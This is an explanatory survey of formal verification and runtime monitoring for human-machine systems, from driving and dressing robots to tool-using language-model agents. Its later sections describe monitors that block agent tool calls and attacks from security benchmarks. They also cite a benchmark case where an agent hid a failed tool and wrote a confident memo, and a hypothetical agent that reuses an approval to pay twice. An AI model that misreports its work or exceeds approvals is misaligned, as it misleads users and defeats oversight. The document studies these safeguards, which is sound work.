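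Gao, Abate and colleagues warn that a suitable controller may not exist even for a state in the tree's starting set. Their theorem that permitted inputs will never run out assumes that such a controller exists.

### Should a machine ever override a person?

These methods treat a harmful command in different ways, so their guarantees depend on different things.

| Method | What happens to a harmful command | What the guarantee depends on |
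|---|---|---|
| Handover (Li and colleagues) | The machine obeys it | The driver's response after the warning |
| Blending (Cubuktepe and colleagues) | The machine mixes it with safer commands | An accurate model of the operator |
| Permitted inputs (Gao and colleagues) | The machine replaces it if it rules out every listed task | An accurate model of the vehicle and its surroundings, and a complete list of tasks |

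Li and colleagues reject ever letting the controller override the driver. An earlier method does this when the controller measures a high level of threat, and they consider it unsafe, mainly because the environment is hard to model fully. In their own system, the driver's input always replaces the controller's. A minimum-risk maneuver is compatible with this position if the car performs it only when the driver does nothing.

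The Royal Majesty illustrates their concern. Its autopilot's data showed the ship on course, so if an officer had seen the shallow water and turned away, a machine with the power to correct departures from the track could have steered the ship back toward the shoal.

Gao and colleagues also give the operator priority, unless the operator's input would make every task impossible. This limit is easier to defend in a parking lot, where the obstacles stand still and the controller knows where they are. A remote operator with a narrow camera view may well know less about them than the controller does.

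Much therefore depends on whether the operator or the controller is more likely to be wrong when they disagree. Suppose a controller overrides every harmful command but also overrides one in 1,000 harmless commands. If one in 100 of the operator's commands is harmful, the controller overrides 100 harmful commands and about ten harmless ones in every 10,000, so about 91 percent of its interventions are correct. If only one command in 10,000 is harmful, about one intervention in 11 is correct. A controller that is a good safeguard for a beginner can therefore be a nuisance, or even a danger, for an expert.

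The consequences of a mistaken override also matter. A parking car that stops for no reason delays its operator by a few seconds, but on a highway the same mistake could cause a collision. The case for overriding is strongest when stopping is safe and the machine can measure the danger directly, for example by measuring the distance to a wall. It is much weaker when the machine relies on a map, an estimated position or a prediction of what other people will do.

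Even in the parking lot, the list of tasks may be incomplete. Both parking tasks require the car to stay inside the lot, so the controller would stop an operator from driving out to escape a fire. A designer could add leaving the lot as another task, or let the operator switch off the corrections, but the guarantee ends once they are off.

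## How can feedback during operation verify and adapt the system?

A proof made before operation relies on assumptions about the operator, the machine and their surroundings. Engineers can check some of these only once the system is running, and feedback can then act on it in three loops.

| Loop | What the feedback changes | Example: a robot that helps a person into a jacket |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | What the machine does now | The pull on the sleeve exceeds the limit, so the robot stops |
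| Model updating | The probabilities in the verified model | This person's sleeve snags more often than expected, so the robot recalculates the risk and slows down |
| Redesign | The specification or the design | People keep reporting pain at forces below the limit, so the engineers lower it |

Only redesign can correct a wrong specification. The position alarm on the Royal Majesty met its specification, so a monitor for that specification would have reported no violation.

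### What a monitor can conclude from a partial run

A runtime monitor observes only the events so far, but a temporal-logic property describes a whole run, which the model treats as endless. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) analyzes a version of linear temporal logic that gives a partial run one of three verdicts: "true" if every continuation satisfies the property, "false" if every continuation violates it, and "unknown" otherwise.

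| Requirement | When a monitor can report "true" | When it can report "false" |
|---|---|---|
| F dressed | As soon as the person is dressed | Never |
| G force below limit | Never | As soon as the force reaches the limit |
| ¬pull U consent | When the person agrees, if the robot has not pulled yet | When the robot pulls first |
| G(request ⇒ F response) | Never | Never |
| G(request ⇒ F[0,5] response) | Never | When a request has gone unanswered for 5 seconds |

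For the fourth requirement, that every request eventually gets a response, a monitor can never reach a verdict. Whatever has happened so far, the robot might still answer every request, which would satisfy the requirement, or the person might make another request that the robot never answers, which would violate it. Amjad and colleagues conclude that no monitor is useful for this property, and they checked all their proofs with a proof assistant. If the requirement includes a deadline, as in the last row, a monitor can detect violations.

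A monitor can never confirm the requirement "the force always stays below the limit", because even after a thousand dressings without a violation, the force may exceed the limit in the next one.

Monitors also depend on the messages they receive. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) points out that messages from the Mars Science Laboratory sometimes arrive out of order, and that lost telemetry can cause false readings in drones. It presents a logic for determining which properties a monitor can still check when messages are lost, repeated, corrupted or swapped. For the dressing robot, a lost message can hide an excessive force, but swapping two neighboring messages cannot, because the reading still arrives. The swap can, however, make the robot seem to have pulled before getting consent when it had actually waited.

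### A verified controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture switches controllers while there is still time to prevent a collision, since detecting the collision itself would be too late. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller without a safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which one runs. Engineers first proposed it as a way to test new controllers on safety-critical systems. *GURU* (2026) credits the pattern to a 2001 paper by Sha and cites later uses in flight control and spacecraft.

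Suppose a mobile robot drives toward a wall at 2 m/s and its safe controller can brake at 1 m/s². It needs 2 meters to stop. If the monitor checks the distance every 0.1 seconds, the robot may travel another 0.2 meters between checks, so the monitor has to switch to the safe controller while the wall is still at least 2.2 meters away. If the engineers can prove a braking rate of only 0.5 m/s² because the floor might be wet, this distance grows to 4.2 meters. The robot is equally safe in both cases, but with the weaker proof, the fast controller has to stop driving 2 meters farther from the wall.

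*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by constructing the safe region during operation to suit the current context. The system also switches between several verified controllers to enlarge the region. In the example, a robot that could tell a dry floor from a wet one could use the shorter distance when the floor is dry. The system stayed safe under injected faults, and it also protected a robot whose main controller had learned by imitation.

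According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), this arrangement is meant to constrain the learned controller's authority, so that the controller operates only while the conditions for safety hold. It does not verify the controller itself, so it is attractive for components that are too complicated to verify.

The fallback has to suit the situation. A dressing robot that freezes while a sleeve is caught on someone's elbow may keep pulling on the arm. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) models a robot that inspects a nuclear store. The robot slows down at a warning level of radiation and stops in place at a critical level, and in both modes it ignores the operator's commands. Once it has stopped, somebody or something has to retrieve it from dangerous radiation,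 so the engineers should verify the retrieval as well.

A safe action can also prevent the system from finishing its task. For example, a detour may keep a drone clear of every obstacle but leave it without enough battery to finish. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore repeats the feasibility check during the mission, testing whether a high-level command would still allow the vehicle to reach its remaining checkpoints, avoid restricted regions and stay within its budget.

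### A dressing robot that updates its own model

A monitor cannot check a probability limit from a single run. If the specification allows the robot to abort at most 10 percent of dressings, one abort does not violate it. To check whether the limit still holds, the system needs a probabilistic model and a way to keep the model's parameters up to date.

*Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (Rafiq, Vázquez and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system for garment snags. Its Markov chain has ten states. During dressing, the robot may notice a potential snag or miss one that then gets worse. When it deals with a snag, it either asks the person for help or tries to free the garment itself. If this works, dressing resumes. Otherwise, the robot aborts and moves its arm home. The other two states are completed dressing and the robot's choice of how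 to respond.

Most of the probabilities are unknown in advance because they depend on the person, the garment and the robot. The model is therefore a parametric Markov chain, in which variables stand for the unknown probabilities. The model checker returns a formula in these variables instead of a single probability.

Part of the model is small enough to work through by hand. When the robot deals with a snag, it asks the person for help with probability a, tries by itself with probability b, and otherwise aborts. The person's help fails with probability f, and the robot then chooses again. The robot's own attempts succeed with probability r. The chance R of freeing the garment is therefore

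R = a(1 − f) + a·f·R + b·r

The middle term covers the case in which help fails and the robot is back where it started. Solving for R gives

R = (a(1 − f) + b·r) / (1 − a·f)

The checker derives such formulas for the whole model before the robot starts work. During dressing, the system only has to insert the latest numbers:

1. Force sensors and the robot's path show whether the garment is catching. A chatbot lets the person report pain or respond to a request for help.
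2. The system revises the probabilities by Bayesian updating, which combines an earlier belief with new observations.
3. It puts the revised probabilities into the formulas.
4. It compares the results with the limits, such as 10 percent for aborted dressings.
5. If a limit is broken, the robot slows down, applies less force or stops.

Running a model checker at every step could take too long, whereas inserting numbers into a formula takes very little computation.

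### Four snags in ten observations

The update rule is a weighted average of the earlier estimate, called the prior, and the share of observations in which the event occurred:

new estimate = c/(c + k) × prior + k/(c + k) × observed share

Here k is the number of observations, and c is the number of observations that the prior is worth. Suppose the engineers expect a snag with probability 0.10 and give this prior a weight of 10. The system then records 4 snags in 10 equally weighted observations:

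10/20 × 0.10 + 10/20 × 0.40 = 0.25

Assume for simplicity that each dressing has at most one snag, that half of all recoveries fail, and that the robot aborts only after a failed recovery. The abort risk was 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05 before the update and is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 after it. This exceeds the limit of 0.10, so the robot changes its behavior even though it may not have aborted any dressings yet.

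Rafiq and colleagues also give older observations less weight, so the estimate can follow changes in the person or the task. Suppose each observation counts 1.2 times as much as the one before it. If the four snags were the most recent observations, the estimate rises to 0.36. If they were the oldest, the estimate is only 0.15, and the abort risk stays within the limit.

With a discount factor of 1.2, the observed share never becomes more precise than an average of 11 equally weighted observations, however long the robot works. The rule does not account for this, because it uses the full count of k observations to weigh the share against the prior. After 1,000 observations, the prior has a weight of 1 percent, and the estimate depends almost entirely on the latest dozen or so observations. A few unlucky dressings can then push the estimate over the limit.

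### Formulas, simulations and physical trials

The evidence for the different parts of the dressing system varies.

| Part of the system | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Chances of freeing or missing a snag, with related costs and rewards | Formulas, evaluated for ranges of assumed probabilities |
| Completion within a time limit, and rewards that shrink with delay | Intended for simulation, with no results in the paper |
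| Slowing down, asking for help and aborting | Physical trials in a laboratory |
| Updating the model from a real person's dressing | No results in the paper |

A companion paper, *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2025), describes the physical trials. They used a Franka Emika Panda robotic arm, mild and severe simulated snags, and reports of pain at different stages of the movement. The trials provide evidence that the robot's immediate reactions work, but they do not test whether the updated model's predictions are correct.

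Rafiq and colleagues conclude from the formulas that strong performance by either the person or the robot can compensate for weakness in the other, but their numbers support this in only one direction. The settings in the appendix give the robot a 5 percent chance of trying by itself, and in one analysis it has a 65 percent chance of asking for help. The table shows results from the short formula above and the full formula in the appendix, which also counts new attempts after an abort.

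| Person's help | Robot's own attempts | Snag freed (short formula) | Snag freed (full formula) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always works | Always work | 70% | 70% |
| Always works | Never work | 65% | 68% |
| Never works | Always work | 14% | 32% |
| Never works | Never work | 0% | 0% |

A helpful person can make up for a robot's lack of ability. When the person is unhelpful, even a capable robot cannot compensate, because it seldom attempts the task by itself. A designer could have the robot do so more often when the person's help keeps failing.

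The printed formula for undetected snags is less reliable. With a detection probability of 0.9 and a 0.2 probability of continuing to watch a potential snag, both within the range of the paper's charts, it gives −0.35, which cannot be a probability. Its value also falls as the probability of continuing to watch rises, although the text describes it as rising.

The requirement that the robot must eventually complete the dressing with a probability of at least 0.9 is also flawed. In the printed model, the robot can start again after an abort, so it eventually completes the dressing with probability 1, even if it aborts nine out of ten attempts. A better requirement would be "no abort until the dressing is complete", with the same probability. The evaluation covers neither this requirement nor the 10 percent limit on aborts.

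### How certain is an estimate of 0.25?

The update produces a single estimate without showing how uncertain it is. If the observations are independent, standard Bayesian statistics can supply a range. In the worked example, there is a 95 percent chance that the snag probability lies between 9 and 46 percent. The corresponding range for the abort risk is about 5 to 23 percent, and there is a 67 percent chance that this risk exceeds the limit.

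A false all-clear is more worrying here than a false alarm, which may be acceptable because slowing down unnecessarily does little harm. With two snags in ten observations, the estimate is 0.15 and the abort risk is 0.075, so the check passes. But there is still a 24 percent chance that the true risk exceeds the limit.

One remedy is an interval Markov model, which uses a range for each unknown number. Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian learning for the robust verification of autonomous robots*, warn that errors in single-value estimates can grow during verification and lead a robot to the wrong decision. For events that happen regularly, they use the same kind of weighted average but with ranges for the prior and its weight.

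Suppose experts disagree about the dressing robot. Their priors for a snag range from 0.05 to 0.15, and the weight ranges from 5 to 20 observations. After 4 snags in 10 observations, the extremes are

lowest: (20 × 0.05 + 4) / (20 + 10) = 0.167

highest: (5 × 0.15 + 4) / (5 + 10) = 0.317

If half of all recoveries fail, the abort risk is between 0.083 and 0.158. The limit of 0.10 lies inside this interval, so the data are not enough to tell whether the robot meets it. A cautious system would act as if the risk were 0.158.

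This interval is narrower than the range of 9 to 46 percent because it reflects disagreement about the prior but not the random variation in a small sample. A system that must judge a person's safety correctly should account for both.

The rate of a disaster that has never happened cannot be estimated by counting. Zhao and colleagues instead start from partial beliefs, such as being 88 percent sure that the rate of serious damage is below a certain value. They combine these beliefs with the time that has passed without damage to compute lower and upper bounds on the estimated rate.

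They tested the method on a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects and cleans the mooring chains of floating wind turbines. Before each cleaning attempt, the vehicle checks which plans keep the probability of mission failure at or below 5 percent and expected energy use within the energy remaining. At the third chain, all eight plans met both requirements. The first attempt failed, using energy and lowering the estimated reliability of cleaning, so only seven plans still met them. A second failure reduced the number to five, and the third attempt succeeded. The mission has no operator, so it does not test the method on human behavior.

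### When the person adapts to the machine

A person being dressed may react to the robot's updates, making earlier measurements obsolete, just as the wheelchair user became careless once the machine made up for bad choices. If the dressing robot slows down after several snags, the person may get impatient and push an arm through the sleeve, which causes more snags and makes the robot slow down further. Discounting old observations helps the model adjust to the person's new behavior, but only after that behavior has changed.

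*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem with a self-driving car and a pedestrian. The car predicts the pedestrian's path and keeps a safety margin around it. The margin is set using conformal prediction, a statistical method that measures how far pedestrians strayed from their predicted paths in earlier runs and finds a distance that covers, say, 90 percent of those deviations. This works if future runs resemble the earlier ones, but a smaller margin changes how the car drives, which changes how the pedestrian walks.

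Their remedy is to allow for the reaction in advance. They assume a limit κ on its strength. If κ is 0.6, shrinking the margin by 1 meter can change the error in the predicted path by at most 0.6 meters. When the data suggest a margin q that is smaller than the present margin r, the new margin is

(q + κr) / (1 + κ)

In a simulation with drones, the initial margin was 8 meters, and the estimate from the data was 1.31 meters. With κ = 0.6, the new margin was 3.82 meters. The system then collected new data and repeated the calculation, and after five updates the margin was about 1 meter.

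The pedestrian simulation shows why the correction matters. When the car simply adopted the margin that the latest data suggested, the pedestrian almost never stayed within it in the early rounds. With the correction, the pedestrian consistently stayed within the margin at the 90 percent target rate. The drone simulation is weaker evidence because even the methods without the correction avoided collisions. The drones' margin did settle, but the theorem that it will do so does not cover them because it requires κ to be below one third.

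These tests modeled the pedestrian as a point that an equation pushed away from the car. To use the method for dressing, engineers would have to measure how strongly a person's movements can change in response to the robot's, which only trials with people can show. They would also need an initial margin known to be safe.

### Sending failures back to the designers

Some failures call for a new design or a new specification. *IDDMBSE* (Baras, Damera and colleagues, 2026) connects test results to the model in which engineers keep a system's requirements. In one demonstration, an optimizer planned routes for three ground robots. After each robot drove its route, the software calculated the robustness score from signal temporal logic and wrote it into the model next to the requirement. Two robots scored 0.199 and 0.999, but the third scored −0.04, a slight violation that the planning had not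 prevented.

The size of the score helps the designers choose a response. A violation of 0.04 suggests that the plan left too little room for driving errors, so they might require a larger margin. If the robot had missed its goal completely, they would have more reason to question the model or the requirement.

Such a change also affects the safety argument, a structured document that links claims about a system to the evidence for them. Regulators and operators may rely on it long after an update has made some of the evidence obsolete. Abeywickrama and colleagues propose continuous assurance, in which the argument changes along with the system.

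They have built the part that works during design. Whenever an engineer saves a file of properties for the nuclear inspection robot, the software runs the model checker PRISM and regenerates the argument, with one claim per property and PRISM's result as evidence. Engineers still have to link the results from a second verification tool by hand.

The rest is a plan in which a monitor would reopen a claim during operation if one of its assumptions failed or confidence in it fell below a threshold such as 0.95. Each claim would carry an estimate of the effort needed to renew its evidence, so that engineers could decide what to recheck first. A simple claim might need only another run of the model checker, while a complicated one might need new modeling and a manual review.

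Automatic regeneration keeps the argument consistent with the formulas, but it cannot tell whether the formulas are right. One property of the inspection robot is supposed to guarantee that a warning level of radiation always triggers the cautious mode. The formula is

P≥1 [F (warning ∧ cautious mode)]

This requires only that the two coincide at some moment in every mission. A robot that slowed down for the first warning and ignored all later ones would satisfy it, while a mission with no radiation warning would violate it. The intended condition is closer to G(warning ⇒ F cautious mode). A separate check in the same paper does require the right speed command after each radiation reading, so the mistake may be harmless here. But the software would copy the wrong formula and its result into the safety argument after every update until someone compared the formula with the sentence it was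 meant to express.

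## Do these methods carry over to language-model agents that people supervise?

An engineer could write down a model of most of the machines discussed so far. The model of the surveillance drone and its operator had around 60,000 states, and the dressing robot's Markov chain had ten. Nobody can write such a model for a software agent that runs on a language model. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, describe agents as systems that break a goal into steps, call outside tools such as browsers and payment services, and adjust their plans to the results, with little human involvement.

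Much of the earlier toolkit does not carry over to language-model agents. Synthesis requires a list of the moves each side can make, but an agent that writes and runs its own code has no fixed list. Its goal is given in ordinary language, so someone must first write a formal specification. Its actions come from a neural network far too large to reduce to a table of states and probabilities. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes verifying a whole system that contains a language model as impractical at present. It recommends runtime verification as a complement, not a replacement.

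An agent's actions are easier to check than its reasoning. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) points out that an agent's reasoning affects the outside world only through its tool calls. A payment call has definite fields, such as a payee and an amount. A program can inspect each call before it runs and block any that breaks a rule. An engineer can then prove that the rule holds whatever the language model does, as the zero-delay proof for the Ipump covered every sequence of button presses.

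### A payment rule and two logs

Take the rule "no payment without prior approval of that amount". It concerns the past, so it needs a new operator: "O p" (once) means that p holds now or held at some earlier step. For every payee x and amount a:

G(pay(x, a) ⇒ O approve(x, a))

Here are two logs from an agent that books a hotel.

| Step | Ordinary log | Log with a reused approval |
|---|---|---|
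| 1 | User approves €80 to the hotel | User approves €80 to the hotel |
| 2 | Agent pays the hotel €80 | Agent pays the hotel €80 |
| 3 | Agent files the receipt | Agent pays the hotel €80 again |

Both logs satisfy the formula. When the agent pays a second time, it is still true that the user once approved paying €80 to the hotel. Most users would say they had agreed to one payment, so the formula needs to specify that each approval covers only one payment.

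Two more operators make this possible. "Y p" means that p held at the previous step, and "p S q" (p since q) means that q held at some step and p has held at every step after it. The single-use rule is:

G(pay(x, a) ⇒ Y(¬pay(x, a) S approve(x, a)))

The formula is true if the user has approved the payment and the agent has not made the same payment since. In both logs, the user approves the payment at step 1, so the program allows it at step 2. In the log with the reused approval, the agent tries to make the same payment again at step 3 without a new approval, so the formula is false and the program blocks the call.

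The single-use rule can also block payments that the user has approved. If the user approves two separate nights at €80 in advance, the agent can pay for only one, because the formula doesn't count approvals. A better design gives each approval its own number and requires the agent to cite an unused one for each payment. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) lists an approval number among the twelve fields that every agent log should record.

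An approval can also become outdated before the agent uses it. Kekatos and colleagues wrote short logs to test a rule that consent to export data expires after 24 hours. Their monitor accepted an export 12 hours after consent and rejected one after 48 hours. But an expiry time would not have prevented the double payment to the hotel if both payments fell on the same day.

All these guarantees assume that every payment passes through the checking program and that only the user can create an approval record. If the agent can also pay by filling in a web form that the program does not inspect, the proof does not cover payments made that way.

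### Blocking calls and checking logs

Xiao and colleagues turn each rule into a small state machine that can either block calls as they happen or check a log afterward. Some rules can only be checked afterward. Suppose a rule requires that every refund eventually be followed by a message to the customer. No single call can break this rule, or any other "eventually" requirement that lacks a deadline. A refund without a message becomes a violation only when the agent's session ends, which is too late to block anything.

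For rules that a program can enforce call by call, the proof proceeds one step at a time. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) proves that in its system, Agent-C, adding a tool's output to a compliant record leaves the record compliant. The proof holds because Agent-C's rules can refer only to the outputs of earlier calls.

How useful an approval rule is depends on what the logs contain. Kekatos and colleagues applied five general rules, each requiring approval before some kind of risky action, to recorded runs from public security tests. In one collection, AgentDojo, the rules flagged 70.1 percent of the runs in which an attack on the agent had succeeded and 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3 percent).

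This result came from the logs rather than the logic. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs examined contained an explicit approval, because the user in that test gives one instruction and has no further turn. The rules therefore flagged every risky type of action, which a list of keywords could also have done. In τ-bench, where agents must get confirmation before changing anything, 52.5 percent of the runs contained explicit permission before the change.

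More specific rules raise fewer false alarms. When Kekatos and colleagues flagged only transfers to payees absent from the earlier account records, the share of harmless banking runs flagged fell from 44 to 24 percent, but detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2 to 70.0 percent. Such a rule depends on trustworthy records, so a monitor also has to check where each record came from. Kekatos and colleagues propose tying each approval to an exact payee and amount, as the hotel rule does, but they could not test this because the logs lacked the necessary fields.

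### When the program asks a person

A program that finds a violation does not have to block the call. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) offers four responses: stop the agent, run a predefined action, have the language model reconsider, or ask the user to inspect the action. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. In the paper's example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and the response is user inspection. If a user asks the agent to send $100 to Bob, the agent sends it without asking if Bob is the user's son, but asks first if Bob is a new colleague.

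In a test of the system, a coding agent received 750 risky instructions. According to the paper's table, the agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules stopped 333 of these programs for inspection. The inspectors let 58 of the 333 through as harmless. Most of the 89 programs that the rules did not stop lacked the flaw that the instruction had asked for.

The researchers served as the inspectors and examined each program's behavior and possible effects. The test therefore provides good evidence for the rules but little evidence about what happens when an ordinary user in a hurry has to answer the question.

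In a test with household tasks, a robot agent without the rules carried out hazardous instructions in nine of ten categories, at rates between 15 and 79 percent. With the rules, it carried out none, while its success rate on safe tasks fell only from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. Checking a rule's conditions took less than 3 milliseconds on average.

Wang and colleagues also had a language model, OpenAI's o1, write the rules. The model's rules caught 87.3 percent of the risky code, but some were too narrow and others too broad. One rule about sensitive files covered only the files named in the examples. Another, meant to prevent unsafe pouring, banned all pouring, so the robot could not have watered a plant.

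### FormalJudge and the hotel in Paris

General rules cannot cover the particular conditions in a user's request. Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *FormalJudge*, check these after the agent has acted:

1. A language model breaks the request into small factual questions.
2. A program reads the answers from the agent's log where it can. A language model answers the remaining questions, each from only the relevant part of the log.
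3. The system writes the answers and the conditions in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification.
4. A logic solver called Z3 determines whether all the conditions hold.

In their example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800 and adds that, if they fly, the hotel must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a flight for $450 that arrives on March 16 and a hotel for $300 from March 15. The total is $750, so the budget condition holds. The condition about dates is

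flight ⇒ check-in ≥ arrival

which is false, because March 15 is before March 16. The solver correctly rejects the booking.

But the formula does not match the request. A hotel booking from March 20 would satisfy the formula but leave the traveler without a room for four nights. The condition should be check-in = arrival. The solver cannot find this mistake, because it receives only the formula, not the user's sentence.

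Zhou and colleagues tested the method on three benchmarks with seven agent models. The table gives the average accuracy across the seven agent models, with every method using Claude Opus 4.5 as its language model.

| Benchmark | What the judge has to detect | Language model alone | Language model that writes Python checks | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | Unsafe behavior | 59.9% | 66.4% | 76.2% |
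| VitaBench | Broken conditions in orders and travel bookings | 66.2% | 69.8% | 74.8% |
| Deceivers | Invented results | 65.4% | 74.7% | 93.7% |

The reported average improvement over language-model judges is 16.6 percent. Calculated from the main table, the gains are 17.7 percentage points over a language model alone and 11.3 over a language model that writes Python. A judge with 7 billion parameters detected more than 90 percent of deceptions by an agent with 72 billion. When Claude Opus 4.5 acted as the agent and received the violated conditions as feedback, its safety score rose from 70.7 to 99.8 percent in three rounds.

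These scores measure agreement with other language models more than with people, because the reference answers came largely from a vote among three leading models, including Claude Opus 4.5 itself. The Deceivers labels follow from the test's design. The researchers broke the agent's tools, and a run counts as deceptive if the agent then gives a substantial answer without mentioning the problem. FormalJudge checks for almost exactly these conditions, so a high score on Deceivers is less surprising than it looks.

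The solver's part is also modest. In one case, an agent could not open a PDF but wrote a confident policy memo about its contents. The language model established that a tool failed, that the answer was substantial and that the agent disclosed no problem. The solver then only had to combine these three values, which a line of Python could also do. The gain over Python checks therefore probably comes mostly from asking better questions.

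The translation from ordinary language into logic remains unproved, as it does for robot commands. The verdict is correct if the conditions express what the user wanted and the extracted facts are true, but the solver cannot check either. Zhou and colleagues trace most of the remaining errors to the steps that produce the conditions and the facts.

### Forty approvals an hour

Asking the user to approve every action could catch cases where formal checks miss what the user meant, but *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) explains why this does not scale. It describes an agent that handles a research leader's mail and appointments, dealing with dozens of items an hour. If there are 40 items and a careful decision takes 30 seconds, approvals take 20 minutes of every hour, which defeats much of the purpose of having the agent. Reviewing only overall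 patterns takes less time but is too coarse to catch, say, a confidential draft that went to a journalist.

They propose that the user set rules before the agent starts, including when it must ask, and then inspect the results and revise the rules. Temporal logic suits the parts of these rules that concern definite actions. For example, a user might allow payments of up to €100 to known suppliers without approval. Fifty payments of €90 would each be allowed but would add up to €4,500, so the user also needs a limit on the total, which the counters in Xiao and colleagues' system can enforce.

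Users who set rules in advance make fewer decisions, but each decision matters more. They must also foresee what their rules permit, which participants in Siu and colleagues' capture-the-flag experiment did badly.

### An approval that nobody read

The hotel log records "user approves €80" as a single event, whether the user compared the dates and cancellation terms or tapped the button during a phone call. A proof that every payment follows an approval therefore shows that somebody pressed the button, but not that they understood what they were approving.

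Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that to intervene, a person needs both the understanding to recognize that something is wrong and the control to do something about it. An approval button provides only the control. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an "illusion of human control", in which people are responsible for preventing harm but cannot do so. They judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which a count of approvals does not measure.

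Formal methods can close a small part of this gap. A model checker can prove that the approval button becomes active only when the screen shows the payee, the amount and the terms of the actual call. This is a visibility property like those for infusion pumps, and it rules out approvals of something the user had no chance to see.

Experiments are needed to find out whether users read the screen. A company could, for example, insert test requests with wrong amounts and count how many its staff reject. If the staff catch only half, the approval step lets half of such errors through, even if the log is complete.

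### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists what a system must enable its overseers to do. It also requires two people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance, before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. Formal checks could cover some of these requirements better than others.

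| Requirement | What a formal check could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the system safely | Pressing stop always leads to a safe state within a set time | Whether the person notices the danger in time |
| Override the system's output | The system never acts on a rejected output | Whether the person recognizes a wrong output |
| Two people confirm a biometric match | Two different accounts confirmed it before any action | Whether both people examined the match |
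| Understand the system's abilities and limits | The screen shows the relevant warnings | Whether the person understands them |
| Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the system | Very little | Almost everything |

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to set clear standards for when oversight is effective or when a person understands a system's limits well enough.

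These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the EU's AI Act. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules for high-risk systems now apply from December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. By October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, and it concerns quality management.

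Even then, Article 14 will not apply to many agents. Nannini and colleagues point out that the AI Act does not define "agent" and that an agent's legal category depends on its use. An agent that screens job applications is high-risk, while one that answers customers and issues refunds usually is not. The hotel-booking agent would probably not be high-risk either, so Article 14 would not require its maker to provide an approval step.

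## What can current formal methods not yet handle?

The US Department of Defense's *Technology Investment Strategy 2015‐2018* (2015) lists obstacles to certifying autonomous military systems. The systems had too many possible states to test and would operate in unpredictable surroundings. Certification also tended to assume that a human operator could make up for a machine's shortcomings. The department expected this assumption to become unrealistic as machines grew harder to understand and operators lost continuous contact with them. Another obstacle was a lack of methods for verifying a system while it runs.

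In a 2018 paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, Haugh, Sparrow and Tate named three limits of formal methods. The methods work only for fairly small systems (scalability), they cannot establish every property that people want (scope), and any change to the system may invalidate the proof (rigidity).

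Research has since turned to some of these gaps. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) examines 181 papers published between 2007 and 2024.

| Approach or subject | Papers (categories overlap) |
|---|---|
| Model checking | 130 |
| Combination of formal methods | 31 |
| At least one learned component | 31 |
| Runtime verification | 24 |
| Theorem proving | 18 |
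| Synthesis of plans | 17 |
| Synthesis of controllers | 15 |

Papers on runtime verification became much more common from 2013 onward. Work on learned components has grown since 2018, but there were still only six papers on it in 2024. Azaiez and colleagues acknowledge that naming model checking, runtime verification and theorem proving in the search terms may have inflated these methods' share. The counts also measure what researchers have tried rather than how well it works.

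*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, June 2026), a report that grew out of a 2024 workshop, still treats the older problems of change, uncertainty and learned components as open challenges.

### More machines, more states

State explosion gets worse when one model covers people, interfaces and machines, because their numbers of states multiply. Suppose a nurse follows a procedure with 20 states and looks after n infusion pumps, each with 100 internal states and a 54-state interface like the Graseby 9500's. Each pump with its interface has up to 5,400 states, so the whole system has up to 20 × 5,400ⁿ.

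Bolton's check of the simplified Ipump with the worst-case operator covered about 611 million states per second, while the check with the task model covered about 39,000 per second.

| Pumps | States, at most | Time at the faster rate | Time at the slower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108,000 | under a second | 3 seconds |
| 2 | 583 million | 1 second | 4 hours |
| 3 | 3.1 trillion | 1.4 hours | 2.5 years |
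| 4 | 17 quadrillion | 322 days | 14,000 years |

These figures are rough, because many combinations never occur and a checker's speed depends on the model's structure as well as its size. But each added pump multiplies the number of combinations by 5,400, so a faster computer helps little.

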